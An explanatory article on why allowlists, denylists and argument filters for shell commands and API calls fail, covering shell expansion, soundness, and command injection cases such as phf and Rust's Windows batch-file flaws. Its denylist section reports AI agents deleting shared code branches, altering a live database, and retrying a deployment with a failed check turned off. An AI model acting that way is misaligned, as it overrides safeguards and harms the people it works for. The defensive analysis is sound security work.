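# Failure modes of allowlists and argument filters for shell commands and API calls

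## Command filters and how a command reaches execution

A command filter checks a command before it runs and either allows or blocks it. System administrators use these filters to let a colleague perform one privileged task without giving them full control of the machine. Web developers use them to keep visitors' input away from the operating system, and cloud providers filter API calls, the structured requests one program sends to make another do something. More recently, the makers of AI agents (language models connected to tools that let their output run commands or call APIs) have adopted them too.

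Most filters compare a request with a set of rules. An *allowlist* specifies what may run, and the filter refuses everything else or sends it for approval. A *denylist* specifies what to block, and the filter lets everything else through. An *argument filter* checks the options and values passed to an allowlisted program or API call.

All of these compare a description of an action with a rule. After the check, other software rewrites the description and looks up the names in it before the action runs. The component that approves or rejects a request (the *checker*) is often a different program from the one that carries it out (the *executor*).

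### From a line of text to a running process

Take a harmless command that counts the lines in some text files:

`wc -l $DIR/*.txt`

Suppose the variable DIR holds the word "notes", and the directory notes contains two files, april.txt and may.txt. The user types the line into a *shell*, a program that reads a line of text, rewrites it by its own rules and starts the programs named in the result. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems specifies each step of the rewriting (The Open Group, 2024).

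The shell first splits the line into tokens. It splits `wc -l $DIR/*.txt` at the spaces into three words, `wc`, `-l` and `$DIR/*.txt`. It hasn't substituted anything yet, so the third word still contains the dollar sign and asterisk. Operators can join several commands in one line, so the shell then works out how many there are, which here is one.

The shell then performs expansion in a fixed order. First it replaces the variable with its value, which turns the third word into `notes/*.txt`. Next it performs field splitting, which GNU's *The Stages of Word Expansion* defines as "subdivision of the text into words". The value "notes" contains no space, so the word stays whole. If the value were "my notes", the shell would split the word in two, and `wc` would look for a file called "my". Double quotes around the variable prevent this. The shell then replaces the wildcard pattern with the names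 of the matching files, and finally removes any quotation marks that the user typed.

Command substitution, one form of expansion, runs a command and inserts its output into the line, so another program may run before the one named at the start of the line. Shells also differ in which expansions they perform. GNU's *Shell Expansions*, part of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, puts a further kind of expansion before all the others and adds another on systems that can support it. To predict the result of expansion, a checker therefore needs to know which shell will expand the line, the values of the variables and the contents of the directories.

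The shell determines which program to run only after expansion. Under the POSIX rules, the command name is the first field left after expansion, which may not be the first word of the text. The shell also carries out any redirection, such as sending output to a file, and removes it from the line, so the program never receives it. The shell then looks up the command name. Because `wc` contains no slash, the shell checks its built-in commands and any user-defined functions, then searches the directories listed in the PATH variable. On a typical Linux machine, it finds /usr/bin/wc.

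What remains is the *argument vector*, the list of separate strings that a program receives when it starts, the first being its name:

```
argv[0]  wc
argv[1]  -l
argv[2]  notes/april.txt
argv[3]  notes/may.txt
```

The shell has turned three words of text into four strings, and nothing in them records that the user typed a wildcard. The hyphen in `-l` also has no special meaning in itself. `wc` treats the string as an option by its own conventions, and another program could treat it as a file name. Argument injection, in which the intended program reads a plain value as an option, depends on this.

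The shell normally makes a copy of itself, and the copy calls the operating system's kernel to run the file. On Linux it uses the system call execve, which takes the file's path, the argument vector and the environment, a second list of strings that holds variables such as PATH. According to Ubuntu's manual page *execve*, the kernel replaces the program inside the existing process instead of creating a new one. The process keeps its ID and, by default, its open files. The path and the first string of the argument vector are separate inputs that match only by convention. If the file is a script whose first line names an interpreter, the kernel starts the interpreter and passes it the script's path, so the program that runs is not the file that the shell found.

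### The path of an API call

An API call usually reaches execution in fewer steps than a shell command, because the parts of the request usually arrive already labelled. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) describes the usual entry point, an API gateway. The gateway maps each request to its endpoint (the operation the caller wants), applies that endpoint's policy, and routes the request to a running service that implements the endpoint.

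The documentation for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, describes the stages. The server first identifies the caller from a certificate or token, and rejects callers it cannot identify. It then decides whether to authorize the request based on the caller's name, the action and the object affected. In the documentation's example, a user named Bob is only allowed to read "pods" (groups of running containers) in a namespace called projectCaribou. The server rejects his requests to change anything there or to read from the namespace projectFish.

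A request to create, change or delete an object then goes through admission control, where further modules can inspect the object's contents and alter or reject the request. Requests that only read skip this stage. Finally, the server validates the object and writes it to its store. Switch's *Access Control*, a guide for users of one cloud service, summarizes the first three stages as questions: who are you, are you allowed to do this, and does this follow the rules?

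Labelled parts show where one argument ends and the next begins, but they do not make the contents safe. Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish between verifying that input is well formed and verifying that it is not malicious. In their example, an API requires a name of fewer than 100 characters, and a caller sends a string that meets this requirement but is also an attack on the database behind the service. The gateway can pass the string as a valid name, and the harm occurs when a later component interprets it as an instruction.

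### Where the checks sit

Filters differ in the point on these paths at which they act, and so in what they have to go on.

| Check | On the path of a shell command | On the path of an API call |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist or denylist | Before the shell, on the raw text; or after lookup, on the program's path | On the endpoint and the action |
| Argument filter | On the argument vector, or on a prediction of it made from the text | On the parameters and the contents |
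| Policy engine | Before the process starts, with caller, program and arguments supplied as data | At authorization and admission |
| Sandbox | Around the running process | Around the service that does the work |

A *policy engine* is a component that evaluates written rules and returns a decision on a request. The rules can depend on more than the command. In attribute-based access control, as Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues define it for US federal agencies, the decision is based on attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions. The engine still only checks requests, and it relies on the caller's description of them.

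Checking the raw text is convenient because it is easy to obtain and to show to a person for approval. But the raw text is also furthest from execution, so the checker has to interpret it as the shell would. If the two interpret it differently (a *parser differential*), the approved command is not the one that runs. A check on the argument vector avoids that problem, but it misses any redirection because the shell has already performed it.

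Unlike a command filter, a *sandbox* is enforced by the operating system and limits what a process can do, whatever its command text says. Most attributes of a process survive the execve call, so a parent can impose limits before starting the program. For example, according to Ubuntu's manual, if a certain attribute is set on the calling thread, the kernel ignores the marking on a program file that would otherwise let the program run with its owner's privileges. A sandbox of this kind doesn't interpret the command or check the intent behind it, so it will let a process delete every file inside the sandbox if its rules permit deletion.

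### Sound filters and useful filters

What should a filter guarantee? Let S be the set of all possible requests, E(s) the effect of executing request s, and P the set of effects that the policy permits. A filter is *sound* if, for every s in S,

if the checker approves s, then E(s) ∈ P.

This condition applies only to requests that the filter approves, so a filter that refuses everything is sound but has no practical use. A *useful* filter also approves most legitimate requests. Let L be the set of requests that people have good reason to make and whose effects lie in P. Usefulness is the share of L that the filter approves, preferably weighted by how often each request occurs. A filter that approves everything has the highest possible usefulness by this measure, but it is unsound if even one forbidden effect is possible.

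Suppose the policy lets a user count lines in files under notes and read nothing else. A filter that approves any line beginning with `wc -l` is useful but unsound, because the rest of the line may name any file on the machine. Requiring every file argument to lie under notes is better, but this still checks names rather than effects, and a file under notes may be a link to one somewhere else. An allowlist that lists only program names has the same weakness to a greater degree. Attackers exploit it with *living-off-the-land programs*, which are legitimate programs, already installed and trusted, used for hostile purposes.

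The notation E(s) omits the state of the machine, which affects the outcome as well as the request. If someone adds a third text file to notes after the check, the same approved line produces a longer argument vector. Strictly, the condition has to hold for every state in which the executor might act on the approval, including any that arises in the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*, the interval between approval and use in which something can change.

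Jones et al. introduced soundness in this sense as the link between a security policy and a protection mechanism, and showed that sound mechanisms for the same program can be combined into a more complete one. A filter that approves a request whenever either of two sound filters does is also sound, because a sound filter approves only requests with permitted effects. The combined filter approves everything that each approved alone. Combining all possible sound filters in this way gives a maximal one, which approves exactly the requests with permitted effects. Jones et al. found that this maximal mechanism exists but cannot always be constructed. For commands, the obstacle is that a request may start an arbitrary program, and no general procedure can work out from a program's text everything it will do, so real filters have to give up some usefulness or some soundness.

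The argument fails if one of the filters is unsound, because the combination also approves whatever that filter wrongly approves. If every filter must agree, one sound filter is enough to make the combination sound, though requiring agreement makes it somewhat less useful. Kubernetes uses both arrangements. A request passes authorization if any configured module allows it, but a single rejection at admission control blocks it. Adding a module can therefore loosen authorization, while an extra rejection at admission control can only make that stage stricter.

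### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which apply directly to filters.

*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. A command filter must therefore check every command in a line, including those that run during expansion, and arguably every program that an approved program starts. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permissions may have changed.

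*Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless it is permitted, which makes design mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake tends to let something through, and nobody may notice in normal use. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may leave through only in an emergency.

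*Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the permissions they need. This protection does not depend on the filter being right. If the account that runs `wc` cannot read the payroll files, a `wc` command that the filter wrongly approves cannot expose them.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and practitioners have adopted them unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of the field while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". That is discouraging for command filtering, because a filter can do little about commands that reach the executor unchecked.

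### Mistakes, hostile users and hostile input

Whether a filter is good enough depends on where the dangerous request comes from. The easiest case is an honest user who makes a mistake, because the requests come from ordinary work and slips follow familiar patterns. A filter that catches the common slips is useful here even if it is unsound, and a short denylist may be enough. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that such features in the unprotected systems of their day could make any breach likely to be deliberate rather than accidental, but they thought it wrong to claim that those systems provided any security.

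A hostile user can search for a request that the checker approves but the policy forbids, and one is enough, however rare such requests are. The checker therefore needs to be sound. A good record under honest use is weak evidence of soundness because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, normal use does not usually include attempts on improper paths, so the flaws stay hidden. A designer also should not count on keeping the rules secret from a hostile user.

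In the remaining situation, a benign program receives hostile input. For example, a web page might let visitors enter the name of a file in notes and receive its line count. The program behind the page builds the `wc` command and submits it under its own account. A visitor controls only the file name, but if the program passes the command through a shell, the shell may interpret text in that name as shell syntax, which is *command injection*. The counterpart for AI agents is *prompt injection*, where a model reads a web page or document and follows text in it as an instruction.

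Even when every component interprets the request correctly, the filter may be enforcing the wrong person's permissions. Suppose that the same program may also read the payroll files for another task, and the visitor enters the name of one. The caller is genuine and the request is well formed, but its effect is permitted only for the program, not for the visitor. Chandramouli and Butcher use the established term for such a program, *confused deputy*, meaning a privileged entity tricked into using its authority for a less privileged one. In the notation above, the filter is sound for the program's permitted set P, but the visitor's permitted set is smaller and the checker has never received it. To refuse the request, the checker would need to receive the identity of whoever the program is acting for, which neither the argument vector nor the program's identity contains.

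## Listing what is allowed and listing what is forbidden

A denylist is sound only if it contains every request whose effect the policy forbids. An allowlist is sound only if every request it contains has a permitted effect. With E(s) and P as before, the conditions are:

- denylist D: if E(s) ∉ P, then s ∈ D
- allowlist A: if s ∈ A, then E(s) ∈ P

On paper the two are interchangeable, since anyone with a perfect list of one kind could get the other by taking everything it leaves out. In practice they demand different knowledge. The author of a denylist has to be right about every request that is not on it, including requests nobody has thought of. The author of an allowlist has to be right only about the requests that are on it. Mistakes therefore have opposite results:

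| Author's mistake | Allowlist | Denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something that belongs on the list | Refuses legitimate work | Lets a forbidden effect through |
| Writes an entry that is too broad | Lets a forbidden effect through | Refuses legitimate work |

The top row is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults. The bottom row is the weak point of allowlists, because a single entry usually covers many requests.

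Installing a new program can also make an unchanged denylist unsound. An allowlist refuses the program until somebody adds it, but can still become unsound if an update gives a permitted program new abilities.

### Why many commands have the same effect

Many commands can produce the same effect on an operating system. When `wc` counts the lines in a file, it uses the kernel to open and read the file, and any other program can do the same if it runs under an account with permission. Editors, search tools, backup programs and compilers all routinely read files. If an administrator tries to keep the payroll file private by denying the usual program for displaying text, these other programs can still open the file, because the kernel checks the account's permissions and not the denylist.

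An interpreter for a programming language carries out whatever a script describes, so a single interpreter can do nearly anything the account has permission to do. A denylist usually identifies a program by its name, but the same program can exist on a disk under several names, and users can write new programs. To forbid an effect, whoever writes the denylist would have to search all the software on the machine for ways of producing it, then repeat the search for the next machine.

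Administrators meet this problem in sudo, a program that lets chosen users run commands with another account's privileges, usually those of the unrestricted root account. Its configuration file can grant a user ALL commands and then exclude some with an exclamation mark. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, the sudo manual, warns that this is "generally not effective" and that such restrictions are "advisory at best". A user who may run everything else can run the forbidden program under another name or start it from inside a permitted one. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)* for sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo in Rust, repeats the warning and adds that allowing all but a few commands "rarely works as intended". Absolute OpenBSD's *The Biggest sudo Mistake* reports that the method is still popular and describes it as a trap even for experienced administrators.

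Excluding commands works somewhat better when the starting set is smaller. One example in the sudo manual allows a user to run every command in one system directory except the shells and the command for switching accounts. If the user cannot write to that directory, a renamed copy of a shell has to go elsewhere, where the entry does not allow it to run. Programs in the directory that can start other programs are still a problem, and the example configuration removes that ability only from the text viewers.

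sudo also offers a direct comparison of the two kinds of list, because it can use either for environment variables. By default it gives each command a minimal new environment and passes on only the variables that its rules permit. An administrator can turn this off, and sudo then passes on every variable that its rules do not deny. Arch Linux's manual page recommends the default, on the ground that nobody can block every potentially dangerous variable.

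*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 real denylists for AI agents. Of the lists that targeted a given file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% missed at least one equivalent command, depending on the operation.

### What a single entry permits

Someone writing an allowlist doesn't have to examine everything else on the machine, but does have to know everything that each permitted entry can do. A sudo entry that names a program without arguments permits it with any arguments, and a wildcard among the arguments can match more than the administrator expected. An entry for an interpreter permits almost anything, whatever else is on the list.

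Even specialists misjudge what an allowlist entry permits. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) searched for risky settings in 3,171 public repositories that configure AI coding agents. Their scanner classed a wildcard entry for a file-search utility as permission to run arbitrary programs, because the utility can start other programs. A second program, which the team had written to check the scanner, gave the same result. This classification was wrong for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose documentation excludes that use of the utility from wildcard approvals. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

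That mistake overstated the danger, but a reviewer could just as easily understate it. What an entry covers depends on the program and on the checker's matching rules, and a new version of either can change it.

### How allowlists widen

An allowlist that is too short blocks legitimate work, and someone has to deal with each blocked request. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this problem for lists of programs that may run on a computer ("whitelist" is the older word for allowlist). In one of its examples, an organization installs a security patch, and the computer blocks the patched program because it no longer matches its entry in the list. The guide advises particular caution with industrial control systems, which have to keep working even during an attack, because an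 allowlist can block a harmless program that the plant needs.

Many products reduce the work of maintaining an allowlist by letting administrators name trusted updaters, such as the software that installs patches. Any file that a trusted updater adds or changes goes onto the allowlist automatically. This avoids many refusals, but anyone who takes over the updater can also add entries. If nobody removes the entry for a superseded version, the computer will also still run that version with its known flaws.

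Other systems ask a person about anything not on the list. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern safe commands.

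The same article reports a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated reviewer that it sells. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with repetition wearing down attention.

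The quickest way to stop the prompts is a permanent approval. Anthropic found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. The article gives 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for interpreter rules that are about as broad, and reports that the share is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they cover only users with a rule, about half did.

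Public repositories contain far fewer such rules. Kapner and colleagues found broad execution grants in 67 of 2,660 agent setups (2.5%), and in 12.6% of the 533 setups that had the relevant kinds of configuration file. But they counted settings that projects chose to share, while Anthropic counted rules among individual users, who may not share their broadest approvals.

A permanent approval also covers more than the user considered, because the user looked at one command in one situation and the rule approves every matching command from then on. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and criticize two for turning a user's choices into policy without a way to prevent or undo the change. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they could not revoke its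 access to a folder from within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening an old session brought it back.

An allowlist tends to grow if adding an entry takes one click and removing it takes a deliberate review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to counter this. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run, and Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest allow rules so that the commands they cover are sent to the reviewer. It finds those rules with a list of patterns known to let arbitrary code run. This list is a denylist for allowlist entries, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

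### Putting an allowlist into service

Much of the NIST guide is about keeping an allowlist strict without stopping people from working. The first decision is how an entry identifies a program. A file name is weak because an attacker can give a malicious file a trusted name. A directory path is also weak unless only administrators can write to the directory. A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, is much stronger, but it changes with every patch. A publisher's digital signature needs less upkeep, but a rule that trusts the publisher alone allows all of its programs, including old versions with known flaws.

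Sedgewick and colleagues consider a combination of signatures and hashes generally the most accurate, but warn that maintaining it can be a significant burden. sudo also supports hashes. Its manual gives the example of a backup script that the user running it can edit. If the script changes, its hash no longer matches and sudo won't run it.

The guide recommends introducing the list in stages:

1. Build the list from a clean machine, so that malware already present does not end up on it.
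2. Run the product in audit mode, which lets everything run and logs it, and use the log to correct the list.
3. Test what happens when software updates arrive. A product that administrators must switch off to install security patches may be unsuitable.
4. Start with a small number of machines, and extend the system once the problems are fixed.
5. Keep trained staff available to update entries, including at short notice when the list blocks something it should not.

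Allowlisting suits centrally managed computers that run a steady set of programs, and the guide strongly recommends it where the risk of attack is high. The guide describes allowlisting as generally impractical for home and small-office machines that nobody manages centrally. For ordinary managed offices, it advises weighing the security benefit against the disruption.

This advice covers which program files may run, not what people do with them. An administrator who follows it can be confident that `wc` is the real `wc`, but not that it will read only the files under notes. The staged approach carries over to command filters more easily, since a log of real commands shows which entries people need and how narrow those entries can be. It should work best on a machine such as a server that runs the same few jobs every night. Developers regularly need new commands that aren't in the log, so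 on their machines the filter will keep refusing legitimate work.

### What denylists are good for

Against an honest user's accidents, a short denylist is cheap protection even if it is unsound, and it leaves almost all legitimate work alone.

AI agents have accidents of this kind. Anthropic's internal incident log describes one agent that deleted branches of code from a shared server after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness, not hostility. A rule that blocked the usual commands for these actions, or sent them to a person for review, could have caught both mistakes.

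An honest human user may well stop and ask after a refusal, but an agent may try another route to its goal. In one incident from the same log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with the check turned off. A denylist is therefore more dependable against an agent's first attempt than against its later ones. In auto mode, Claude Code hands the decision to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

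Denylists also work well when the forbidden items are few and known. For example, if an allowlist permits all of a publisher's programs, a short denylist can exclude old versions with known flaws. The author can complete such a list because it names specific files, which a hash can identify, rather than an effect that any number of programs could produce.

Finally, a denylist can supplement another barrier. If it can only refuse requests, it cannot let through anything the other barrier would block. For example, the settings that accompany *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of coding agents in social science, let the agent run shell commands freely, deny a short list of items that covers web access and files holding credentials, and run the shell in a sandbox. A web command missing from the denylist still fails if the sandbox also blocks the network, but it can reach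 the web if the sandbox leaves the network open.

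## Command injection: data read as instructions

Allowlist entries and programs often fix part of a command and leave a gap for a value, such as `wc -l` followed by any file name. Command injection occurs when an interpreter treats some of that value as instructions. This is possible because the program joins its own text and the outside input into a single string that doesn't record which characters came from where, so the shell applies its grammar to all of it.

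### A definition based on structure

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition of command injection for web applications. Under this definition, an injection occurs when input changes the syntactic structure of the command the programmer intended. Su and Wassermann developed the definition for SQL, the database query language, and briefly extended it to shells.

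A parse tree shows that structure. Take the web page from earlier that counts the lines in a file of the visitor's choice. Suppose the program behind it works inside the directory notes, adds the file name to the end of `wc -l` and a space, and gives the result to a shell. If the visitor enters april.txt, a simplified parse tree looks like this:

```
command
├── word   wc
├── word   -l
└── word   april.txt     <- input
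```

Now suppose the visitor wants a file called "team list.txt", with a space in its name:

```
command
├── word   wc
├── word   -l
├── word   team          <- input
└── word   list.txt      <- input
```

In the tree for april.txt, one node holds the whole input and nothing else. The tree for "team list.txt" has no such node, because each word holds only part of the input and the command node also holds `wc` and `-l`. The shell passes on two file names instead of the intended one, and `wc` looks for two files that probably don't exist. The input has changed the structure even though the visitor meant no harm. An input that adds a second command fails the same test.

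The formal version allows the programmer to choose what kinds of input are acceptable. Let q be the finished command, i₁ to iₙ the inputs, and f₁ to fₙ any filters that the program applies to them first. Let U be the set of grammar symbols that an input may stand for, here just "word". An input is a *valid syntactic form* if a single node, labelled with a symbol in U, covers exactly that input. The command q is an injection attack if:

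- q has a valid parse tree, and
- for some k, fₖ(iₖ) appears in q but is not a valid syntactic form in that tree.

The first condition excludes strings that the interpreter would reject as ungrammatical. The second refers to the tree of the whole command because the same characters can have different meanings depending on where they appear. For example, a shell treats a semicolon as ordinary text inside quotation marks but as the end of a command outside them. A filter that checks only the input therefore cannot determine how the shell will treat the semicolon.

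Su and Wassermann turned the definition into a check that runs just before the query reaches the database:

1. Put a marker at each end of every input, and keep the markers in place while the program builds the query.
2. Parse the marked query with a modified grammar, which accepts a pair of markers only around a complete symbol from U.
3. If the parse fails, block the query. If it succeeds, remove the markers and send the query on.

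Su and Wassermann proved that this check allows exactly the grammatical queries that are not attacks under their definition. They tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attack requests and allowed all 3,824 legitimate ones, taking an average of about 3 milliseconds per query. The attacks came from lists that other researchers had compiled, so nobody had designed them to defeat this check. Su and Wassermann also acknowledge that an attacker could search for the marker strings. The experiment covered only SQL, and a version for shells would need the grammar of whichever shell runs the command.

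A filter can meet the criterion without being sound in the sense used here. If the visitor enters the name of a payroll file, the tree has the same shape as it does for april.txt, but the effect may be forbidden. A value that the program reads as an option (argument injection) can also meet the criterion, because it can occupy a single word. Su and Wassermann also assume that the programmer's fixed text is correct, so they don't count it as an injection when a program deletes the wrong table because of a programmer's mistake.

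### Several commands in one line

The most serious changes to a command's structure add another command. Shells let users put several commands on one line, separated by semicolons. For example, `wc -l april.txt; date` counts the lines in a file and then prints the date. A newline also separates commands. Other operators make the second command depend on whether the first succeeded, or pass the first command's output to the second.

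Nested commands are harder to spot. If a command substitution supplies an argument, the line still starts with the outer command's name and may contain no separator.

A filter that approves every line beginning with `wc -l` doesn't check the rest of the line, which can contain other commands. The filter has to apply complete mediation within the line, approving it only if it would approve every command in it, including nested ones.

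Refusing any line that contains a separator character is a cruder method. It blocks harmless lines in which the character appears inside quotation marks, and it works only if the list of separators is complete. Parsing the line avoids these needless refusals if the checker parses it the same way the shell does. Even then, two commands that are each acceptable may do harm together, whether they arrive on one line or as separate calls.

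### phf and the missing newline

In the 1990s many web servers produced pages by running small programs under a convention called the Common Gateway Interface (CGI). One of these programs, phf, came as an example with two popular servers, NCSA's and Apache. In March 1996 the Australian Computer Emergency Response Team (AUSCERT) warned of a flaw in phf. CERT/CC (1996), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, reprinted the warning because the problem was serious. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

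phf added a visitor's input to a command string and passed the string to `popen`, a library function that runs it through a shell. Before doing so, it called a routine that escaped special characters, so that the shell would treat them as ordinary text. The routine worked from a list that included the semicolon and the ampersand but not the newline. As CERT/CC explained in a technical description, a newline in the input made `popen` interpret one string as two or more commands.

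A remote visitor could use this to run commands with the privileges of the web server process. Some sites were exposed without choosing to use phf, because the server's installation could include it even though the server didn't need it.

The patch added the newline to the routine's list. A later update to the advisory reported an identical copy of the routine in the source code of NCSA's web server, which needed the same change. AUSCERT went further, recommending that sites disable such programs where nobody needed them and rewrite the others to avoid shell-based library calls entirely. It also advised running the server's child processes under an unprivileged account to limit the damage from any similar flaw.

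The routine used a denylist of characters, which is much more manageable than a denylist of commands because a shell's grammar has a limited number of special characters and a programmer can look them up. The routine still missed a character that wasn't obscure.

### Batch files on Windows

On Unix-like systems, a program can start another program without a shell by passing a list of arguments directly to the kernel. Most programming languages have a function for this, and programmers reasonably use it for untrusted values. According to the documentation for the Rust programming language, Rust's version passed arguments on unchanged, and no shell would evaluate them.

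On Windows this was not always true. *CVE-2024-24576*, the Rust team's advisory (Albini, 2024), explains that Windows passes a new program all its arguments as a single string, which the program has to split itself. A language's library therefore has to join the argument vector into one string and quote it so that the receiving program will split it correctly. This usually works, because most programs follow the same conventions for splitting.

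The exception is `cmd.exe`, the Windows command shell, which has its own splitting rules. SecurityWeek's *‘BatBadBut’ Command Injection Vulnerability Affects Multiple Programming Languages* describes how Windows starts `cmd.exe` when a program asks it to execute a batch file, which is a script of shell commands. A programmer could therefore end up using a shell without calling any function that mentions one.

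Rust's library escaped arguments for batch files, but not thoroughly enough, so an attacker who controlled an argument could make `cmd.exe` run other commands. The Rust team rated the flaw (CVE-2024-24576) critical for programs that pass untrusted arguments to batch files on Windows. Other uses of the function were safe. The problem extended beyond Rust, and a CERT/CC note lists four CVEs and links to advisories for Rust, PHP, Node.js and Haskell. According to the note, Microsoft had documented some of the difficulties with quoting as early as 2011.

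Albini reports that `cmd.exe` is so complex that the Rust team found no way to escape arguments correctly in all cases. The team improved the escaping and changed the function to return an error whenever it cannot escape an argument safely. As a result, some legitimate calls may now fail.

This fix was also incomplete. Five months later, the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024) reported that the library applied the new protection only to file names ending in one of the two batch-file extensions. Windows ignores certain trailing characters in file names, so it could run a batch file whose name did not end in either extension. The team judged the severity low because few programs would meet the conditions, and the next release extended the protection to all batch files.

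The escaping routine in phf was written for strings that a shell would read, but it missed one of the shell's separators. Rust's developers had to escape arguments for a shell with much less regular rules, and also predict when Windows would start that shell. Their original escaping did not handle all of the rules, and their first fix missed some cases in which Windows starts the shell.

### Escaping, rejecting and avoiding the shell

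These cases involve three kinds of repair.

| Repair | Legitimate input it refuses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Escape special characters | None, if escaping is always possible | Knowing the interpreter's rules and where in the command the value will go |
| Reject special characters | Any value that contains them | A complete list of characters to refuse, or a safe list of characters to accept |
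| Pass an argument vector without a shell | None | No later component parsing the values as commands |

Escaping is attractive because it preserves the input, but the right escaping depends on where the value appears. Su and Wassermann describe a shopping page that escapes every quotation mark in its input. This protects a name, which the query puts between quotation marks, but not a card type, which is a number and appears without them, so an attacker can alter the query there without using a quotation mark. Escaping can also fail later, if the program stores a value and then uses it to build another query.

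Rejecting characters is simpler than escaping them, since the programmer doesn't need to know how to neutralize them. But a list of characters to reject can have the same omission as phf's list. A list of characters to accept is safer, because forgetting one only causes valid input to be rejected. Rejection can also turn away people whose data contains punctuation. In Su and Wassermann's example, a ban on single quotes would exclude a customer named O'Brian. Rust's repair escapes what it can and rejects the rest.

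Passing an argument vector avoids the question of which characters are special. In Python, the two ways of counting lines look like this:

```
subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", name])
```

The upper version builds a line and gives it to a shell. The lower one starts `wc` directly with three strings. If `name` is "team list.txt", it arrives as one string and `wc` finds the file. On a Unix-like system, a semicolon or newline in the name is also treated as an ordinary character. The programmer has fixed the command's structure before the input arrives, and no shell parses it again. Placeholders in a database query give the same protection, because the database always fills them with plain values.

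The *Secure by Design Alert* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI recommends using a library function instead of starting another program wherever possible. For example, a Python developer should create a folder with Python's own function. If no suitable function exists, the alert recommends passing the command and its arguments as an array. It also suggests that manufacturers automatically reject new code that passes a string to a shell. Requiring argument arrays is easier to enforce than requiring correct escaping, because a tool can find calls to a shell much more easily than it can verify that an escaping routine is complete.

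Passing arguments as a vector prevents most command injection, because most of it needs a shell to parse the value. It doesn't help when something downstream parses the value again, as happens when the program that receives the vector is itself a shell or passes its arguments to one. Windows passes arguments to a new program as a single string rather than a vector, and it always runs batch files through `cmd.exe`. For batch files, a developer therefore has to escape untrusted values, reject them, or avoid passing them at all.

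A program that runs commands without a shell has to expand wildcards and connect commands to each other itself. This matters little for a web page with one fixed task, but it is a bigger problem for a filter whose users submit whole command lines, because combining commands is much of what they want a shell for.

### How common the flaw remains

In 1996, AUSCERT recommended avoiding shell calls, and CISA was giving much the same advice in 2024. CISA (2024) announced its alert that July, citing recent campaigns in which attackers exploited three command injection flaws in network edge devices, which connect an organization's network to the outside. The attackers could run code on the devices without logging in. The alert describes such flaws as long preventable but "still a prevalent class of vulnerability".

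Operating-system command injection is CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of types of software flaw. It ranked ninth in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), down from seventh the year before. The ranking combines how often each type occurs with its average severity, and it is based on 39,080 vulnerabilities, according to the *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

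The flaw ranks higher among vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CWE-78 rose from third place to first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses*, which applies the same scoring to CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It accounted for 20 of the 182 vulnerabilities analysed, or about 11%, while the next type on the list accounted for 14.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* suggests that the two rankings may differ because some flaws are easier to exploit and some give attackers more of what they want, such as the ability to run code. Some kinds of attack are also easier for defenders to detect, so the catalogue of exploited flaws may overstate them. The drop from seventh to ninth is weak evidence of improvement, because a type of flaw can lose places just because others gain them. MITRE ranks CWE-77, a broader category of command injection,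 separately at 23rd, so the figures for CWE-78 may not capture every case.

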